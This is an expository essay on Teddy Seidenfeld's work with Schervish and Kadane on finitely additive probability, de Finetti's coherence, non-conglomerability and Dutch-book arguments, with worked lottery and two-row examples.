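# Teddy Seidenfeld on finite additivity, non-conglomerability and sure-loss coherence

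## Betting prices, sure loss and infinite sets of possibilities

Subjective theories of probability treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, which they usually explain in terms of betting. In the best-known version, by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. Their prices are rational as long as nobody can combine the bets into a sure loss for that person. This standard yields the familiar rules of probability when there are finitely many possibilities. With infinitely many, it is much less clear what the standard requires, or whether avoiding a sure loss is enough for rational belief.

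Teddy Seidenfeld (born 1948), a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on that question for more than four decades with two statisticians there, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Their work began in 1979 in Kadane's graduate seminar on de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*. Seidenfeld recalls in an interview with Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler, in *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, that the class had shrunk to the three of them by about the fourth week, when it reached conditional probability. They spent the rest of the term on finite additivity, the weak addition rule that de Finetti favoured. Their first joint paper on it appeared in 1984.

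### Previsions and called-off bets

De Finetti called the price a *prevision*. A person's prevision P(X) for any quantity X whose value depends on how things turn out is the price at which they will either buy or sell X. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, write the resulting bet as β[X − P(X)], where β can be any real number. The person buys X if β is positive and sells it if β is negative. An event is treated as a quantity that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Its prevision is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs, and that price is the person's probability for the event.

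Suppose someone prices three such tickets on a football match at 0.50 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.30 for an away win. An opponent sells this person all three tickets for 1.10. The person collects exactly 1 whatever the result, and so loses 0.10. If the prices had added up to 0.90, the opponent would have bought the tickets instead, and the person would have taken in 0.90 and paid out 1. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

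The person's conditional probability P(E | F) is the price at which they will take either side of a *called-off bet* on E, which is cancelled, with stakes returned, unless F occurs. Let F be rain tomorrow and E the postponement of the match, and suppose the person quotes P(F) = 0.50, P(E | F) = 0.60 and P(E and F) = 0.20. The first two prices multiply to 0.30, not 0.20. The opponent therefore has the person sell a ticket on "E and F", buy a called-off bet on E given F, and buy six-tenths of a ticket on F.

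| What happens | Sell "E and F" at 0.20 | Buy E given F at 0.60 | Buy 0.6 of F at 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match postponed | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Rain, match played | +0.20 | −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| No rain | +0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The person escapes only by making P(E and F) equal to P(E | F) P(F).

### De Finetti's coherence condition

De Finetti's general standard is *coherence*. A person's previsions are coherent if, for every finite selection of quantities X₁, …, Xₙ and every choice of real numbers β₁, …, βₙ,

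sup { β₁[X₁ − P(X₁)] + … + βₙ[Xₙ − P(Xₙ)] } ≥ 0,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all the states the world might be in. Incoherent previsions are those for which some finite set of bets loses more than a fixed positive amount ε in every state. The condition thus restricts the opponent in two ways. They may combine only finitely many bets, and the loss they inflict must have a floor above zero.

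Coherence makes probability *finitely additive*: if E and F cannot both occur, then P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F), and likewise for any finite number of such events. If the two sides differed, an opponent could trade a ticket on "E or F" against separate tickets on E and F and profit from the difference. Conversely, no finitely additive probability is open to a Dutch book. Each bet at its prices has expected value 0, so any finite combination of them does too, but a combination that lost more than some ε > 0 in every state would have an expected value of −ε or less. Neither part of this argument requires adding infinitely many terms.

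*Countable additivity* is the stronger rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, … also add up, so that P(A₁ or A₂ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. De Finetti's condition does not imply it. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov adopted countable additivity in the 1933 book that founded modern probability theory. Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity versus Countable Additivity*, recounts that the subject has developed on that basis ever since.

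### A lottery over the positive integers

The standard counterexample is a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer, exactly one of which wins. The person sees no reason to favour any ticket, so they give each the same probability. If that probability were positive, say one in a million, the probabilities of a million and one tickets would add up to more than 1. Each ticket must therefore have probability 0, and so must every finite set of tickets. Finite additivity holds, but countable additivity fails, because the probabilities of all the tickets add up to 0, while the probability that some ticket wins is 1.

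A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is *merely finitely additive*. The integer lottery is also *purely finitely additive*, meaning that it has no countably additive part. Although each ticket has probability 0, infinite sets of tickets can have positive probability. For example, the person may give 1/2 to the even numbers. Giving every ticket probability 0 does not determine the probabilities of infinite sets, and "uniform" can mean several things. Schirokauer and Kadane compared three of these meanings in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* (2007). According to Bingham, any probability that agrees with limiting frequencies is unchanged when all the numbers shift by the same amount, and any probability unchanged by such shifts gives 1/m to each remainder class on division by m, but neither converse holds.

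De Finetti held from about 1930 that a person may have such beliefs. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti’s critique of countable additivity*, traces the position to de Finetti's first paper on the subject and his later exchange of letters with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. De Finetti objected that countable additivity dictates opinions by forcing a person to give "practically the entire probability to some finite set of events", as quoted by Bartha (2004) in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*. If the tickets have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven have more than 99 per cent of the total. Under any other countably additive assignment, some finite set of tickets also has more than 99 per cent, though the set may have to be much larger. Yet the axiom allows a fair lottery with a million tickets and a uniform draw from all the real numbers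 between 0 and 1. De Finetti found it strange that a purely formal axiom should rule out equal chances only in the case between these two, a countably infinite lottery. Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, takes the central point to be that de Finetti thought of consistency requirements as something like logic, and that countable additivity went beyond their proper scope.

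Howson and Peter Urbach doubted that the lottery makes sense, objecting that any actual process for picking an integer would favour the early ones. Bartha answers that this concerns physical chance, not belief. Someone who picks blindly between a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.9 chance of tails should give heads a probability of 0.5, despite knowing that neither coin is fair. Similarly, someone who does not know which tickets a lottery machine favours may be indifferent between them. Bartha does not claim that this is decisive, since anyone who rejects the appeal to symmetry among tickets can also reject it among machines. But de Finetti needs to claim only that a uniform opinion is permissible, and the objection seems too weak to show that it is not.

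The American statistician Leonard J. Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities from preferences among acts, followed de Finetti. He thought it "a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate" and preferred to keep it as a special hypothesis for certain contexts. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, finds two mathematical reasons for this view, the integer lottery and Savage's wish to give every set of states a probability. The usual measure of length on the real line leaves some sets without any length. A finitely additive extension of it covers them all, and Savage believed that no countably additive extension could. Liu replies that the existence of such an extension depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. He adds that Savage himself had reservations about uniform distributions, having conceded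 that a postulate of arbitrarily fine equal partitions could fairly be called "flagrantly ad hoc". These replies damage Savage's case more than de Finetti's, which rests on what a person may believe about the lottery.

With countable additivity, one can find the probability that a Poisson-distributed count with mean λ is odd by adding the probabilities of 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives ½(1 − e^(−2λ)). Finite additivity alone does not justify this infinite sum, which Bingham, for one, is unwilling to give up.

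### Why both restrictions matter

The integer lottery is coherent only because de Finetti limited the opponent in both ways. The first limit allows the opponent only finitely many bets. The person prices every ticket at 0, so they are willing to give each one away. If they give away all of them, some ticket wins and they must pay its holder 1. This certain loss of a full unit requires infinitely many bets, because any finite number of tickets might all lose. Bartha states the general result that if the ticket prices p₁, p₂, … sum to less than 1, a person who sells every ticket ends up with (p₁ + p₂ + …) − 1, which is negative.

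Many philosophers have taken this as a Dutch-book proof of countable additivity. De Finetti called the reasoning circular, arguing that only someone who already accepts countable additivity has reason to think that infinitely many fair bets are fair when taken together. The argument would also rule out the uniform distribution on the real numbers between 0 and 1, which is standard and countably additive. Each point has probability 0, so a ticket on it has a fair price of 0, and a person who gives away one ticket for every point loses 1 for certain. Anyone who uses infinite books against the integer lottery therefore needs a reason to allow only countable ones. Schervish and colleagues suggest a more technical motive for de Finetti's restriction to finitely many bets, which is that infinite sums of gains and losses may not exist or may depend on the order of the terms. This can happen in general,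 but not in the lottery, where all but one of the terms are 0 in every state.

Bartha prefers to say that the person has no price for a single ticket. Any positive price is too high, and 0 is too low for a ticket that might pay off. The person can still judge two tickets equally likely to win by being willing to swap a bet on one for a bet on the other. This keeps the equal chances and avoids the sure loss, but it gives up de Finetti's assumption that every event has a price.

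The requirement of a minimum loss matters even when there is only one bet. Let X be the quantity that equals 1/i if ticket i wins. For any whole number N, X is at most 1/N unless one of the first N − 1 tickets wins, which has probability 0. So the prevision P(X) is at most 1/N for every N, and must therefore be 0. The person will then give X away for nothing and lose 1/i if ticket i wins. They lose in every state, but the losses have no positive lower bound. The supremum of the payoffs is 0, so the condition is met.

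Seidenfeld (2023), in *Some Finitely Additive Probabilities and Decisions*, describes the same situation as a choice between two options. One pays −1/n in state n and the other pays 0 in every state. The second is better in every state, which is simple dominance, but it is not better by at least some fixed positive amount, which would be *uniform dominance*. Both have expected value 0 under the integer-lottery probability, so a person who holds that probability is indifferent between them. Schervish and colleagues point out that, by the stricter standard of financial theory, a price of 0 for X is an arbitrage opportunity, because a buyer pays nothing and is certain to gain, however small the gain. The betting argument does not settle whether such a person is irrational or only indifferent to losses that can be as small as one likes.

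### Conditioning on events of probability zero

The lottery also poses a problem for the usual account of conditional probability. Suppose the organisers announce that the winning ticket is either 7 or 8. The textbook formula divides P(E and F) by P(F), which here is 0 divided by 0. Called-off bets do not yet solve this problem. A bet that stands only if an event of probability 0 occurs has expected value 0 at any price, so the coherence condition would let the person quote 0.99 for ticket 7 and 0.99 for ticket 8, each given that one of the two wins. They would lose 0.98 if either ticket won, but nothing otherwise.

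De Finetti and the American mathematician Lester Dubins closed this gap by taking conditional probabilities as basic. For every event G that is possible, even if its probability is 0, P(· | G) must itself be a finitely additive probability with P(G | G) = 1. The different conditional probabilities must also fit together by the product rule

P(E and F | G) = P(E | F and G) P(F | G)

whenever F and G can occur together. If G is certain, this is the rule that the prices for rain and postponement broke. In the lottery, let G be the event that 7, 8 or 9 wins, F the event that 7 or 8 wins, and E the event that 7 wins. Equal treatment of the tickets gives 1/3 on the left and 1/2 × 2/3 on the right. The rule would equally allow someone to hold ticket 7 twice as likely as ticket 8 given that one of them wins, although both have probability 0. Standard countably additive theory handles such cases differently,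 through regular conditional distributions, which it defines relative to a whole family of events and not to a single one.

Under these rules a person has a conditional probability for every event given every cell of an infinite *partition*, a division of all possibilities into non-overlapping events called cells. A probability is *conglomerable* in a partition if the probability of every event lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the cells. This always holds when there are finitely many cells, because the product rule makes P(E) a weighted average of P(E | cell). In the integer lottery, with one cell for each ticket, every weight is 0, so this argument does not apply. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 1984 that every merely finitely additive probability fails to be conglomerable in some partition.

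## Two rows of numbers and the 1984 theorem on non-conglomerability

Conglomerability can fail with only two rows of numbers. Dubins sent the original example to de Finetti privately, and Seidenfeld and Schervish used the version described here with coin tosses in a 1983 paper. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to pick a positive integer. After heads, they pick i with probability 1/2^i, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. After tails, they toss again, and either pick in the same way or run the integer lottery, in which every ticket has probability 0. The outcome is (i, 0) if the number i comes up after heads on the first toss, and (i, 1) if it comes up after tails.

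| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column i | Sum over all points | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2^(i+1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Row 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/2^(i+2) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Row 1 has probability 1/2, but the probabilities of its points add up to only 1/4. The lottery adds the other 1/4 to the row as a whole but adds nothing to any single point. The row still has a probability of more than 1/4 after any finite number of points is removed from its start.

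Now suppose the person hears which number came up, but not how the coins fell. Column i has probability 1/2^(i+1) + 1/2^(i+2) = 3/2^(i+2), and a third of that lies in row 1. So the person gives row 1 a probability of 1/2, but 1/3 given any number they could hear. A ticket on row 1 costs 1/2, while every called-off version of it costs 1/3. Each column has positive probability, so the textbook formula gives all of these conditional values, and the failure does not come from conditioning on null events.

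### Ranges and averages

A probability is *disintegrable* in a partition if the probability of every event is the average of its conditional probabilities given the cells. The example violates this condition too, because any weighted average of the column values is 1/3. Disintegrability implies conglomerability, because an average lies within the range of the numbers averaged. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved the converse for the case where conglomerability holds for all bounded quantities, not only events. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *On the Equivalence of Conglomerability and Disintegrability for Unbounded Random Variables*, gave a condition under which the equivalence extends to unbounded quantities.

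For events alone, the converse is false. Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017), in *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, present a probability on the positive integers, with cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, in which the even number in each cell has conditional probability 1/3. A certain collection of these cells has total probability 1/3. Averaging the conditional probabilities of "an even number from that collection" gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but the event's probability is 1/12. Its conditional probabilities are 1/3 inside the collection and 0 outside it, so 1/12 is within their range, and every other event's probability is also within the range of its conditional probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, had stated the equivalence for events as well. The error does not affect their main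 proofs, which deal with conglomerability directly.

### How large the failure can be

The 1984 paper starts from a theorem of Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt, by which every finitely additive probability splits into two parts:

P = (1 − β)P_C + βP_D,

where P_C is countably additive, P_D is purely finitely additive, and β is a unique number between 0 and 1. In the two-row example β is 1/4, the weight of the lottery.

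Schervish and colleagues first prove (in their Theorem 2.3) that no failure of conglomerability in a countable partition can exceed β. Suppose that P(E) exceeds P(E | hᵢ) by at least b for every cell hᵢ. Multiplying the inequality P(E | hᵢ) ≤ P(E) − b by P(hᵢ) and adding over all the cells gives

Σ P(E and hᵢ) ≤ [P(E) − b] Σ P(hᵢ) ≤ P(E) − b.

The events "not E", "E and h₁", "E and h₂" and so on also form a countable partition. In any such partition the cells' probabilities add up to at least 1 − β, because the countably additive part contributes that much on its own. Hence

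1 − β ≤ P(not E) + Σ P(E and hᵢ) ≤ P(not E) + P(E) − b = 1 − b,

and so b is at most β. If P(E) is too low instead of too high, the same argument applies to "not E". A countably additive probability has β = 0, and therefore never fails in a countable partition.

With the columns as cells, the gap in the two-row example is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is less than the permitted 1/4. Regrouping the points widens it. Let E be the part of row 1 beyond column k, which has probability 1/4 + 1/2^(k+2). Pair each point (m, 0) with the point (m+k, 1), and put the k leftover points of row 1 in the first cell. In every cell after the first, the row-0 point is 2^(k+1) times as probable as its partner, so E has conditional probability 1/(2^(k+1) + 1). The leftover points can only lower this value in the first cell. The gap is therefore at least

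1/4 + 1/2^(k+2) − 1/(2^(k+1) + 1).

| k | P(E) | Highest P(E given a cell) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.281 | 0.059 | 0.222 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.008 | 0.246 |

As k grows, the gap approaches 1/4 without reaching it. E keeps the lottery's full 1/4, which no single cell contains, while the other points in each cell increasingly outweigh the points of E there.

Theorem 3.1 of the 1984 paper generalizes this. If P has β > 0, takes infinitely many different values and is defined on a sigma-field (a collection of events closed under complements and countable unions), then some event and some countable partition give a gap as close to β as one likes. The proof finds an event E with probability near β or higher that can be split into pieces whose probabilities have a very small sum. It then distributes those pieces among infinitely many cells so that the rest of each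 cell is at least n times as probable as its piece of E. Every cell has positive probability, so this result, like the two-row example, uses only the textbook formula.

A probability with only finitely many values needs a different argument, because it cannot give positive probability to infinitely many separate cells. For these probabilities, Theorem 3.3 gives the same conclusion under two further conditions. P must be defined on every subset of the space, and its conditional probabilities, including those given events of probability 0, must obey the product rule of de Finetti and Dubins. The extreme case is a probability that gives every event either 0 or 1, so that its probability-1 events form an *ultrafilter*. If a probability of this kind that meets these conditions gives each point 0, then β is 1. This means that for any ε > 0, some event with probability 1 has conditional probability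 below ε in every cell of some partition.

In Berti and colleagues' statement of the combined result, the largest failure of conglomerability over all events and all countable partitions equals β, whichever coherent conditional probabilities the person adopts. On a sigma-field, a probability is therefore conglomerable in every countable partition exactly when it is countably additive. They note that this confirms what de Finetti had repeatedly maintained. Someone could avoid the conclusion by assigning probabilities to a smaller collection of events, but Schervish and colleagues note that any finitely additive probability on a smaller field extends to all subsets, so this person would have to refuse every extension. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends the result to uncountable partitions, where countably additive probabilities can also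 fail to be conglomerable.

### Lévy's grid

An older example, which the literature credits to the French mathematician Paul Lévy, uses all pairs (i, j) of positive integers. Every pair has probability 0, and E is the event that i is less than j. If i = 5, only five values of j make E false, and together they have conditional probability 0. So E has probability 1 given i = 5, and the same holds for any other value of i. By the same reasoning, E has probability 0 given any value of j. Conglomerability would require P(E) to be 1 in the partition by i and 0 in the partition by j, so it fails in at least one of the two partitions. In the original version, the person also has to choose conditional probabilities given null events. Berti and colleagues remove that complication by giving each value of i and each value of j positive probability, while each pair still has probability 0.

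The grid is more dramatic than the two rows, but we cannot tell from it which partition conglomerability fails in. That depends on P(E), which the description does not specify.

### Choosing the partitions in advance

The theorem guarantees a failure in some partition, but not in any particular one. Schervish and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of countable partitions, some merely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them. To see how, take a probability that gives every event 0 or 1 and every point 0. Suppose that some set A has probability 1, and that each cell of a partition contains at most one point of A. Every cell then has probability 0, so the person can choose the conditional probabilities. Given a cell that contains a point of A, they can put all the conditional probability on that point. P(E | cell) is then 1 if the point lies in E and 0 otherwise,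 and averaging over the cells gives P(E). In the two-row example, the columns have positive probability, so the conditional probabilities are already fixed.

To find a suitable A, the 1984 proof uses *Ramsey ultrafilters*, which supply one for every partition except those in which a single cell already has probability 1. The proof cites a textbook theorem for their existence. But standard set theory (ZFC) cannot prove that they exist, as *On coarse geometry of separable dual Banach spaces* (2025) notes. Many exist under the continuum hypothesis, the further assumption that no infinite size lies between those of the integers and the real numbers. *Order structure of P-point ultrafilters and their relatives* (2024) describes this result and Kenneth Kunen's construction of a model of set theory that contains no Ramsey ultrafilters.

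The result about finite lists can be proved without Ramsey ultrafilters. We start with a countably infinite set of points. If some cell of the first partition contains infinitely many of them, we keep only those; otherwise, we keep one point from each cell. Infinitely many points remain in either case. We then repeat this step on the remaining points for each of the other partitions in the list. For every partition, the final set either lies inside a single cell or has at most one point in each cell. ZFC proves that some 0-or-1 probability gives this set 1 and each point 0, which is enough for the result. A Ramsey ultrafilter gives a stronger result, in which a single unconditional probability works for every finite list, with conditional probabilities chosen to suit the list.

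Mixing can also destroy conglomerability in a given partition. The two-row probability is itself a mixture, with weights 3/4 and 1/4, of a countably additive probability and the lottery on row 1. Each is conglomerable in the columns when taken alone. The lottery gives every column probability 0, so for the lottery alone we could set the probability of row 1 given each column to 1, its unconditional value. In the mixture, however, each column gets all its probability from the countably additive part, so that part alone fixes the conditional values. Schervish and colleagues make the point with a starker pair of rows and show that mixing can also repair a failure. If we mix the two-row probability half and half with a copy in which the rows are swapped, each row has probability 1/2 both unconditionally and given every column. But β is still 1/4, so by Theorem 3.1 the new mixture fails to be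 conglomerable in other partitions, by amounts arbitrarily close to 1/4.

For some partitions, a conglomerable probability can closely approximate a non-conglomerable one, but for others Dubins found finitely additive probabilities that no disintegrable probability approximates. The 1984 paper describes a class of these that differ from every conglomerable probability by nearly 1 on some event.

### Jaynes's objection

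The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the whole subject rested on a mistake. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft textbook chapter, he argues that one should do all the arithmetic on finite sets and pass to the limit only at the end. Since conglomerability always holds on finite sets, he concludes that it cannot fail in an infinite set that is a well-defined limit of finite ones.

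Jaynes's main target is Lévy's grid. He starts with a finite grid in which i takes M values, j takes N values, and all pairs are equally likely. With M = N = 100, the probability that i is less than j is 0.495. The conditional probability falls steadily from 0.99 given i = 1 to 0 given i = 100, so the overall probability is well inside the range of the conditional probabilities. As the grid grows, the conditional probability for any fixed i tends to 1, but there are always values of i near the far edge for which it is low. The overall probability depends on the ratio R = M/N. It tends to 1 − R/2 if R is at most 1, and to 1/(2R) otherwise. Someone who starts with the infinite grid has discarded R, which is needed to determine the answer.

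Jaynes gives a similar diagnosis of an example that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed in 1986. Someone rolls a four-sided die many times and records the faces, which form two pairs of opposites. Whenever a face comes directly after its opposite, they erase both from the record. The probability that the last roll erased a pair is at most 1/4 given any record before that roll, but supposedly at least 3/4 given any final record. Jaynes calculates that with n rolls and y faces left, the probability is very nearly (n − y)/(2(n − 1)), which equals 1/4 when y has its expected value. He attributes the 3/4 to a different prior, which treats all earlier records as equally likely instead of all sequences of rolls.

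These are fair criticisms of the two examples as their proponents usually tell them. The two-row example is a harder test, because it specifies every probability that the argument needs. Following Jaynes's advice, we keep only the first N columns, moving the remaining probability in row 0 to the point (N, 0) and the remaining probability in row 1, including the loose 1/4, to (N, 1). With N = 10, row 1 has conditional probability 1/3 given each of the first nine columns and about 0.996 given column 10, which itself has probability of about 0.251. The weighted average is exactly 1/2. At every N, the last column balances the others in this way. As N grows, that column moves past any fixed column, so the probability of row 1 given a fixed column settles at 1/3, while its overall probability stays at 1/2. Both limits are definite without any further ratio like R, and they are the values in Dubins's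 example.

Jaynes could still reply, correctly, that the limit is not well defined for every event. For example, the probability of "row 1 in an even-numbered column" rises by about 1/4 when N is even and falls again when N is odd. Otto Nikodym proved that if the probabilities of all events did converge, the limit would be countably additive. So no sequence of finite problems can fully determine a probability that is finitely but not countably additive.

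A defender of finite additivity can accept all of this. For de Finetti, a probability is a person's opinion about the infinite set itself, and coherence does not require that opinion to be the limit of anything. Jaynes's rule then excludes opinions that are not limits, but it does not show that the theorem is wrong. Jaynes nearly agrees when he writes that the real issue is whether "an infinite number of zeroes can add up to one".

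De Finetti replied to Dubins that such surprises are "inevitable unforeseen complications" of passing from the finite to the infinite, and seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, calls this disingenuous. In Dubins's original version, tails always leads to the lottery, so tails has conditional probability 0 given any number. The person is undecided between heads and tails while knowing that any observation will make them certain of heads. Howson proposes to exclude this with a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. In the original version, each proposition "it was not tails with number i" has probability 1. The rule therefore requires "it was not tails" to have probability 1, which contradicts its assigned probability of 1/2.

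However, the rule does not exclude the version with 1/3. Every point in that version has positive probability, so only the certain event has probability 1, and the rule is satisfied automatically. Excluding that example requires a stronger principle, such as countable additivity.

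## Bets on the two rows and the limits of de Finetti's Dutch-book argument

The person in the two-row example will pay 1/2 for a ticket on row 1, but only 1/3 once they know the column, whichever column it is. Seidenfeld and Schervish's *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983) works out how this affects the person's choices by comparing two bets. Bet f is an even-money bet on row 1, and bet g risks 1.20 to win 0.80 on row 0.

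| Bet | Result in row 1 | Result in row 0 | Value now | Value given any column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| g | −1.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.13 |

Someone who must choose between f and g prefers f now but knows that they will prefer g after hearing the column, whichever it is. If they hear it before choosing, they will take g, which is worth −0.20 at their present prices, instead of f, which is worth 0. They should therefore pay up to 0.20 not to hear the column, even though the information is free.

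Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) whether someone can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. Reading the column does this for row 0, whose probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 whatever the reading. If probability is countably additive and there are countably many possible readings, the average of the later probabilities must equal the earlier one. The chance of rising from 1/2 to 2/3 is then at most 3/4, because a 3/4 chance of reaching 2/3 contributes 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 to the average, which is all of it.

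### A sure loss of one-sixth

An opponent can profit from the change in price. The person buys a ticket on row 1 for 1/2, learns the column, and sells the ticket back for 1/3, losing 1/6 every time. Regrouping the points, as in the proof of the 1984 theorem, raises the loss to almost 1/4, the weight of the lottery.

This does not violate de Finetti's condition, which concerns the prices a person quotes at one time. To make the scheme a Dutch book in that sense, the opponent must fix every bet in advance. The opponent must sell the person a ticket on row 1 and, for each column, buy from them a called-off ticket on row 1 at 1/3. If the opponent stops after column 10, the outcomes are as follows.

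| What happens | Probability | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| One of columns 1 to 10 | 0.7493 | −1/6 |
| Row 1, beyond column 10 | 0.2502 | +1/2 |
| Row 0, beyond column 10 | 0.0005 | −1/2 |

The average is exactly 0. Covering more columns barely reduces the chance of winning 1/2, which always stays above 1/4. The winning states disappear only when the opponent covers every column. No other finite selection of bets would guarantee a loss either, because the person's prices are coherent.

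Testing the person's opinions by their accuracy leads to the same difficulty. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, compare fair prices with forecasts that carry a penalty for error. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, and a forecast given a column counts only if that column comes up. If the person forecasts 1/2 for row 1, and 1/3 for row 1 given each column, the total penalty is 13/36 in row 0 and 25/36 in row 1. Changing all these forecasts to 5/12 would lower the total by 1/72 in every state, but this improvement, too, requires changing infinitely many forecasts.

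### Does an infinite book prove anything?

A defender of finite additivity can deny that a rational person must be safe against infinitely many bets. Vann McGee's "airtight Dutch book" (1999) supports this reply, because its victim has an ordinary, countably additive opinion about a fair coin. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the bets:

| First tails on | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
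|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |

The series continues this way, and if the coin never lands tails, only bet 1 counts and the person again loses 1. Each bet has an expected value of +1, so the person welcomes each one, but taking them all guarantees a loss of 1. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, treat this as one of a family of puzzles. They conclude that Dutch-book arguments have no force in infinite cases and that reasonable degrees of belief need not be countably additive.

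Their defence of standard decision theory relies on the idea that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves to a plan. The two-row person fits this description, because a binding promise not to resell the ticket would prevent the sure loss and, at their present prices, would cost them nothing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that the idea has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

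McGee's book also differs from the two-row book in that its stakes grow without limit. The two-row opponent never stakes more than one unit on a bet, and at most two bets are in force in any state, so the total is the same in whatever order we add the bets. Lopez-Wild cites unpublished lecture notes from 2003 in which the statistician David Freedman allows infinite series of bets only if their running totals stay within a fixed bound. Under that rule, an opponent can make a Dutch book against every merely finitely additive probability, but not against a countably additive one. The rule allows the two-row book, whose running totals stay between −1/2 and 1/2, but excludes McGee's.

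Lopez-Wild prefers a different test, which admits an infinite series of bets if the expected values of its running totals converge to the expected value of the whole. He concludes that merely finitely additive beliefs are irrational. But the two-row book fails this test, because by the person's own expectations every running total is worth 0 while the complete book is worth −1/6. Lopez-Wild gets from bounded totals to convergent expectations by the dominated convergence theorem, which relies on countable additivity. Freedman's rule is thus the better basis for the argument. It answers the comparison with McGee, though a defender of merely finitely additive beliefs can still ask why accepting each bet in a bounded series commits anyone to accepting them all.

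### The 1983 argument

Seidenfeld and Schervish's main argument addresses that last question. In the two-row case, let the wager W be a ticket on row 1. Let Y be a lottery over the columns whose prize for column i is a ticket that pays 1 if the point lies in row 1 of that column.

1. The person's price for W is 1/2.
2. Given any column, the person would exchange the prize that Y awards there for 1/3 in cash.
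3. If every prize in a lottery is worth 1/3 when the person receives it, the lottery is worth 1/3. So the price of Y is 1/3.
4. W and Y pay the same amount in every state. The person therefore has two prices for the same payoffs, and loses 1/6 by buying W and selling Y.

De Finetti's defender has to reject step 3, but the step is indisputable when the prizes are cash. A lottery that pays 1/3 in every column is a payment of 1/3, so coherence requires a price of 1/3. The defender must therefore distinguish prizes like cash from prizes like the tickets in Y, whose value still depends on the row.

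Savage's theory builds this distinction into its axioms. The seventh, P7, extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible results. Roughly, if a person finds an act at least as good as each possible result of a second act, taken as a fixed prize, they must find it at least as good as the second act. The same rule holds with "no better than" in place of "at least as good as". Merely finitely additive probabilities satisfy P7. It does not apply to the tickets in Y because they are not fixed prizes. Seidenfeld and Schervish consider replacing P7 with P8, which compares the acts within each cell of a partition and needs no fixed prizes. Under P8, someone who prefers g to f given every column must also prefer g overall, but the two-row person does not. By the 1984 theorem, every merely finitely additive probability on a sigma-field leads to a similar violation of P8 in some partition.

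Seidenfeld and Schervish conclude that three claims cannot all hold:

- Rational belief reduces to rational preference, so the Dutch-book argument fixes the standard for belief.
- Finitely additive probability is coherent.
- Rational preferences need not include any prizes that have the same value in every state.

Giving up the last claim is a bigger concession than it may look, because a person's preferences do not reveal which prizes have constant value. Schervish and colleagues illustrated this with currencies in 2006. Suppose someone's prices for tickets that pay in dollars imply that two states are equally likely, and a euro is worth $1.10 in the first state and $1.20 in the second. If the tickets pay in euros instead, the same person's prices for the two states are 0.478 and 0.522.

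A change of unit can turn a countably additive probability into a merely finitely additive one. Suppose an asset pays n dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Its usual expected value is $2, but Schervish and colleagues note that coherence also permits any higher price, because the payoff has no upper limit. If the person's price is $4 and the asset serves as the unit of payment, then the price of receiving one unit if heads first comes on toss n is (n/2ⁿ)/4 units. These prices add up to 1/2 instead of 1, although the dollar prices of the same events add up to 1. Without a prize of constant value, we cannot tell from the person's preferences whether their beliefs are countably additive.

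### Privileged states or a further requirement

One way to block step 3 is to apply dominance in only one partition. In later lectures, Seidenfeld presents de Finetti's theory this way, with a privileged partition of states. If the states are the individual points of the two rows, neither bet dominates the other, because f is better by 2.20 at every point in row 1 and g is better by 1.80 at every point in row 0. Preferring g given each column then does not oblige the person to prefer g now.

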